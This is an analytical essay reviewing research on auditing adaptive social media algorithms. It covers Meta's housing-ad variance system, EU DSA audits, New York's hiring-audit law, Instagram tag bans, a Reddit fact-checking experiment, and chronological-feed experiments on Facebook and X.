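Imana and colleagues tested the system without relying on Meta's figures. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads, budgeting $20 per ad, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were really for things like hair products, golf, education and insurance, because Meta can reject advertisers who run real housing ads without the label.

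The system clearly reduced variance by race, from above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. These figures probably make the system look more effective than it was, because Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. But the change in who saw the ads does not depend on that estimate. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

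On average, the correction reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less, including the group that had been seeing it too little. Researchers call it levelling down when a gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. It can be avoided, since Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

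Meta could also meet the targets in other ways without delivering ads fairly. The targets are based on impressions, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by gender. Every ad also counts equally, regardless of how many impressions it gets. In a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues found that exempting the largest 19% of ads would leave out 79% of impressions. They did not show that Meta exempts large housing ads, only that the settlement would allow it.

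These results support Matias and Wright's view that passing a bias test does not make an outcome just. But their argument is stronger for harms than for opportunities. Nobody gains when police harass a second neighbourhood, but Black families do gain if they start to see housing ads that Facebook used to show mainly to white families, as long as the total number of people reached doesn't shrink. For housing ads, a bias test is useful but needs a second measure, such as how many people in each group saw the ad.

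Who chooses the test matters as well. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black, close to the result with no correction.

### Auditing software that keeps changing

Auditors have often treated algorithms as fixed. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms and quoted an earlier definition of an audit as an analysis of outcomes from "a fixed algorithm or defined model". Bandy adopted a broader definition that covers any algorithmic system in public use, but excluded nine papers on how people experience or perceive algorithms because they studied human rather than machine behaviour. That boundary is sensible for a review, but it excludes the human behaviour that forms part of a feedback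 loop.

A fixed model gives the same results until someone changes it, so one careful audit can remain valid for a long time, but auditors have to test an adaptive algorithm repeatedly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors had followed a standard rooted in financial auditing, which involves inspecting documents, interviewing managers and checking that controls work at the time of the visit. This suits a company's accounts, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. Auditors of different platforms also applied the same legal requirements inconsistently.

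A platform's own explanations can also mislead an auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites earlier research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, instead observed TikTok's software through three pairs of automated accounts. Each pair had a supposed minor and a supposed adult with the same interests, and the study recorded 7,095 videos over ten days. The Act bans ads to minors based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of their personal data, and TikTok's formal ads showed no sign of it. But the Act counts something as an ad only if the platform is paid to promote it. Other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, closely matched the minors' interests, and the match was five to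 eight times as strong as in formal ads to adults.

The test used only three pairs of accounts, so the exact ratio may not hold more widely. The method is still better suited to an adaptive algorithm than interviews with managers are, and researchers could repeat it every few months to detect changes. Because automated accounts follow a script, they can show how TikTok responds to a teenager's interests but not how a real teenager's interests change after weeks of such videos. To learn that, researchers have to study real people, as they do in field experiments.

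### New York's hiring law and the EU's rule on feedback loops

Wright and Matias have also studied New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Matias and their colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

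The law gives employers much discretion over whether it covers their software, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. Wright, Matias and colleagues called this "null compliance". The published audits divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men has a ratio of 0.75 for women. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. Employers' discretion may partly explain these high ratios, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply. The tests were feasible, but the law gave employers too much control over whether to publish them.

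Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

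The article covers only feedback loops that carry bias, which is narrower than Matias and Wright's concern. A ranking algorithm may help a harassment mob grow without treating any group differently. The Act also lists targeting job ads, but not housing ads, as a high-risk use.

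## Instagram and Reddit: measuring how people and algorithms react to each other

In 2014, someone stole intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence, and the pictures spread on Reddit. According to Matias and Wright, users clicked on them and upvoted them, so Reddit's ranking showed them to more people, who did the same, a pattern they call herding.

Matias and Wright do not measure how much Reddit's ranking added to the pictures' spread. They acknowledge that gossip sites also published the pictures and that file-sharing servers distributed them. Google searches for Lawrence's name peaked that year too, so many people were looking for the photographs anyway. To separate the ranking's effect from that demand, a researcher would need similar posts that Reddit had ranked differently.

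### Instagram's restricted tags

In 2012, after pressure from advocacy groups, Instagram blocked searches for some tags people used to promote eating disorders and self-harm, and put warnings on others. People began to misspell the tags. Matias and Wright write that the promoters gained popularity and that activists had unknowingly pushed Instagram into making the platform more harmful to young people.

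Matias and Wright rely on *#thyghgapp* (2016), in which Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in Instagram communities that promote eating disorders. The team tracked misspellings of tags that Instagram had restricted and found that the spellings grew more elaborate over time. Communities that used them had 15–30% more participation and support. Their posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than those of the larger community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help, It Makes It Worse* (2016).

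The study shows that people got around the restrictions, but not that the restrictions made anyone worse. The people who learned a new spelling were probably the most committed members to begin with, and they would have posted more, and more disturbing, material under any tag. Instagram was also growing quickly in those years. And the posts cannot show how many teenagers searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up, which was the benefit Instagram hoped for.

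People may also have changed the spelling for reasons other than evasion. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts and noted that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. If so, some of the later misspellings might have appeared even if Instagram had lifted the restrictions.

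The case is also an odd example of an adaptive algorithm, because a list of blocked searches changes only when staff edit it, and there is no evidence that the software adapted as people did.

Instagram could have learned more by first restricting a random half of the tags and comparing what happened to the two halves. It could have tested Chancellor's alternatives in the same way. These were to leave the tags searchable but show links to organisations that offer help, or to suggest recovery-related terms in the search box.

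### Fact-checking on r/worldnews

Matias ran a randomised test of this kind in r/worldnews, a Reddit community of over 14 million subscribers who share and discuss news from outside the United States. He released the results as a preprint in 2020, and *Scientific Reports* published them in 2023 as *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*.

The volunteer moderators wanted readers to fact-check sensational articles, but this could have backfired. If Reddit's software treated all comments, including those debunking an article, as a sign of popularity, or if a busy discussion drew in more voters, fact-checking would push the article up the ranking, where more people would see it. Matias developed this hypothesis over several months of conversations with dozens of community leaders.

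The moderators listed news sites that readers often reported as unreliable, including the Daily Mail, the New York Post and The Sun. These sites supplied about 2.4% of the 914 articles submitted each day. When someone posted an article from a listed site, Matias's software, CivilServant, randomly did nothing, placed a message at the top of the discussion asking readers to post links to further evidence, or placed the same message with an added suggestion that they downvote low-quality articles.

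An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology approved the study and waived informed consent from individuals. Matias therefore sought the community's consent, and the moderators gave the software access. Most platforms do less before they test something on their users, but this consent was still limited because subscribers do not elect moderators.

The analysis covers 1,104 discussions between December 2016 and February 2017. The software recorded each article's score and its position in the top 300 every four minutes for seven hours, but complete ranking data exist for only 516 articles. In the table, a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the message had no effect.

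| Outcome, compared with no message | Fact-check message | Fact-check and vote message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a comment includes a link to evidence | Higher (p = 0.003) | Higher (p = 0.032) |
| Best rank the article reached (planned test) | No clear effect (p = 0.08–0.09) | No clear effect (p = 0.19) |
| Rank over time (later analysis) | Up to 25 places lower | No clear effect |
| Vote score over time (later analysis) | Lower | Lower |
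| Average comments per discussion (61 with no message) | 12 | 22 |

The messages changed what readers wrote. Matias estimates that the fact-checking message could add a link to 27 of the 494 comments that articles from these sites received each day. That estimate assumes people keep commenting as much as before, but discussions with the message averaged a fifth as many comments as those without it. A few very long discussions can distort these averages, but the message may have raised the share of comments with evidence without raising the number of such comments.

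The evidence on the algorithm is weaker. Matias predicted that fact-checking would raise an article's rank, but he found no clear effect in either direction in the test he had registered in advance. He then ran a separate analysis for each four-minute interval, adjusting for how many other articles with messages were in the ranking. In this analysis, the fact-checking message lowered an article's rank, by 25 places in the largest of 105 estimates. Reddit's first page usually showed fewer than ten articles, so a drop of that size would hide an article from most readers, but the typical effect was smaller.

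Matias thinks the planned test failed because articles with and without messages competed in the same ranking, so that when one fell another rose. This competition probably explains only a little of the failure, because an article without a message gains just one place when an article with a message drops below it, and the listed sites supplied too few articles for many such swaps. The later analysis adjusts for whether moderators had removed an article, which could distort the result if the messages or the links that readers posted influenced the moderators' decisions. Moderators could see both, and they removed more than half of the articles from these sites.

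Votes are the most likely explanation for the lower rank. Reddit's published code, which was incomplete and out of date, ranked posts by age and score (upvotes minus downvotes), and both messages lowered scores. Yet asking readers to downvote did not lower articles' rank any more than asking them only to fact-check. Matias could not tell why because he could not see individual votes. Fewer comments might also have lowered the rank, or a lower rank might have led to fewer comments. The experiment did not isolate this second effect, which would be the other half of the feedback loop.

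Matias and Wright say that in the experiment, a community learned effective ways to stop Reddit's algorithm from promoting harmful content, without changing the software. That claim is too strong because the result appeared only in an exploratory analysis. The study also classified articles by publisher and did not check whether any particular article was false. Its clearest contribution is evidence that the feared backfire is unlikely in this community. Without that evidence, a cautious moderator might reasonably have decided against fact-checking.

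### Turning off Facebook's feed algorithm

Much larger experiments have tested the opposite direction, how algorithms affect people. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta randomly moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

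The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why. In UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had been around too long for a change to matter, or that people had other sources of information.

Another problem emerged a year later, when researchers pointed out that the usual feed, which served as the control, had changed partway through the experiment. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and around the start of November Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit misinformation about the election. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about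 24% in this period.

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If it made up 10% of the chronological feed, it would make up 5.9% of the algorithmic feed. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to about 7.8%, so the ordinary algorithm would still show less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but the difference would be roughly half as large. This estimate is rough because the emergency measures covered just over half of the experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

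Meta told Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared against the algorithm in use at the time and that their conclusions stood. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reported that Thorp decided the paper needed no correction but published an editorial to warn readers.

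The comparison was valid for those months, and the criticism bears more directly on what people saw than on their attitudes. But the comparison cannot show how Facebook's feed normally works, because the control group was under emergency rules. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raises the same objection to a newer study. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way scientists register experiments in advance, and that the timing of most of the 63 measures is still not public.

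### Turning on X's feed algorithm

Researchers can avoid depending on a company if users can change the feed themselves. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants included existing users of each feed, so the experiment measured the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. In all, 4,965 people completed it.

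Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which agrees with the Facebook result. Turning it on moved people in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of political attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither switch affected party identification or hostility towards the other party.

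The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues checked what these users would see with the algorithm off, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for users who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5).

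This is good evidence that exposure to an algorithm can have lasting effects, but the experiment did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect on attitudes persists by comparing two groups of people who had chosen different feeds before the study. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who choose to turn an algorithm off may also differ in ways that surveys do not record.

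### What randomising individuals can miss

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that experiments on individuals often cannot answer questions about a whole society. They compare social media to a power grid. If researchers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, but raising it at enough substations makes the whole grid fail, including the untreated ones. Either way, treated and untreated substations look alike, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that demand does not cause blackouts.

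Social media users are connected in a similar way. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. Suppose an algorithmic feed raises its user's hostility to political opponents by 1 point, and living among people who all use such feeds raises it by another 4. An experiment that gives 1% of users a chronological feed will find a difference of 1 point, but switching everyone would lower hostility by 5. The experiment measures the first effect correctly but misses the larger one because both groups live among the same people.

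Turning something off also does not simply undo the effects of turning it on. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine a study where long-time users of the language app Duolingo stop using it for a week. These users would lose almost none of their fluency, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing. The result on X fits this reasoning and may explain why Facebook users' attitudes did not change.

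These problems complicate Matias and Wright's advice that field experiments should involve as few people as possible. Small experiments are sensible when a test may cause harm, but they reveal less about effects that appear only when many people change at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend running longer studies, randomising larger units such as connected parts of a network, and combining experiments with simulations and observational data. Matias's experiment partly did this by randomising whole discussions, so its results included how readers reacted to one another and how the algorithm reacted to them all.

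Outsiders rarely have the access for larger designs. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen (2025) note that testing a platform's features usually requires the platform's cooperation, which companies seldom give. They were responding to a study that avoided this requirement by using a browser extension to reorder posts on X. The study found that moving posts with partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down changed how people felt about the other party. An extension that reorders one person's feed cannot change what that person's friends see.

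### Whether the results generalise

According to the essay, Rob Kitchin thinks general knowledge of how to change algorithms may be unattainable, because algorithms adapt to different and changing social settings and engineers keep rewriting them. The experiments give this view some support. Reddit changed its ranking shortly after Matias began, so he had to leave out the first ten days of data. Meta changed its feed in the middle of a study it had helped to run. The estimate of 25 places comes from one community in early 2017 and can't be assumed to hold on Reddit today.

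In their 2021 paper, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues agreed that scientists could not yet answer basic questions about these systems, but saw this as a reason to build a new science with the urgency of medicine or climate science. In later work on experiments they found, somewhat encouragingly, that studies agree fairly well on whether a platform's design changes what people see, and disagree mainly about how this affects people's attitudes and society.

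Matias's position is closer to theirs than to Kitchin's, but he writes that one experiment cannot provide general guidance about other algorithms, and that his result might not hold if people tried to defeat the intervention. He also argues that policymakers and scientists would benefit from knowing that such effects can occur, even if they last only until the next software change. This knowledge seems useful to the r/worldnews moderators too, since they needed an answer for their own community and could repeat the test after an update.

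A general science needs results that recur on different platforms. One candidate is that turning off the feed algorithm for a few weeks or months did not measurably change political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 or on X in 2023, despite different owners, users and software. Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of turning on X's algorithm also occur on other platforms, and this is harder to study where almost everyone already uses the algorithm.
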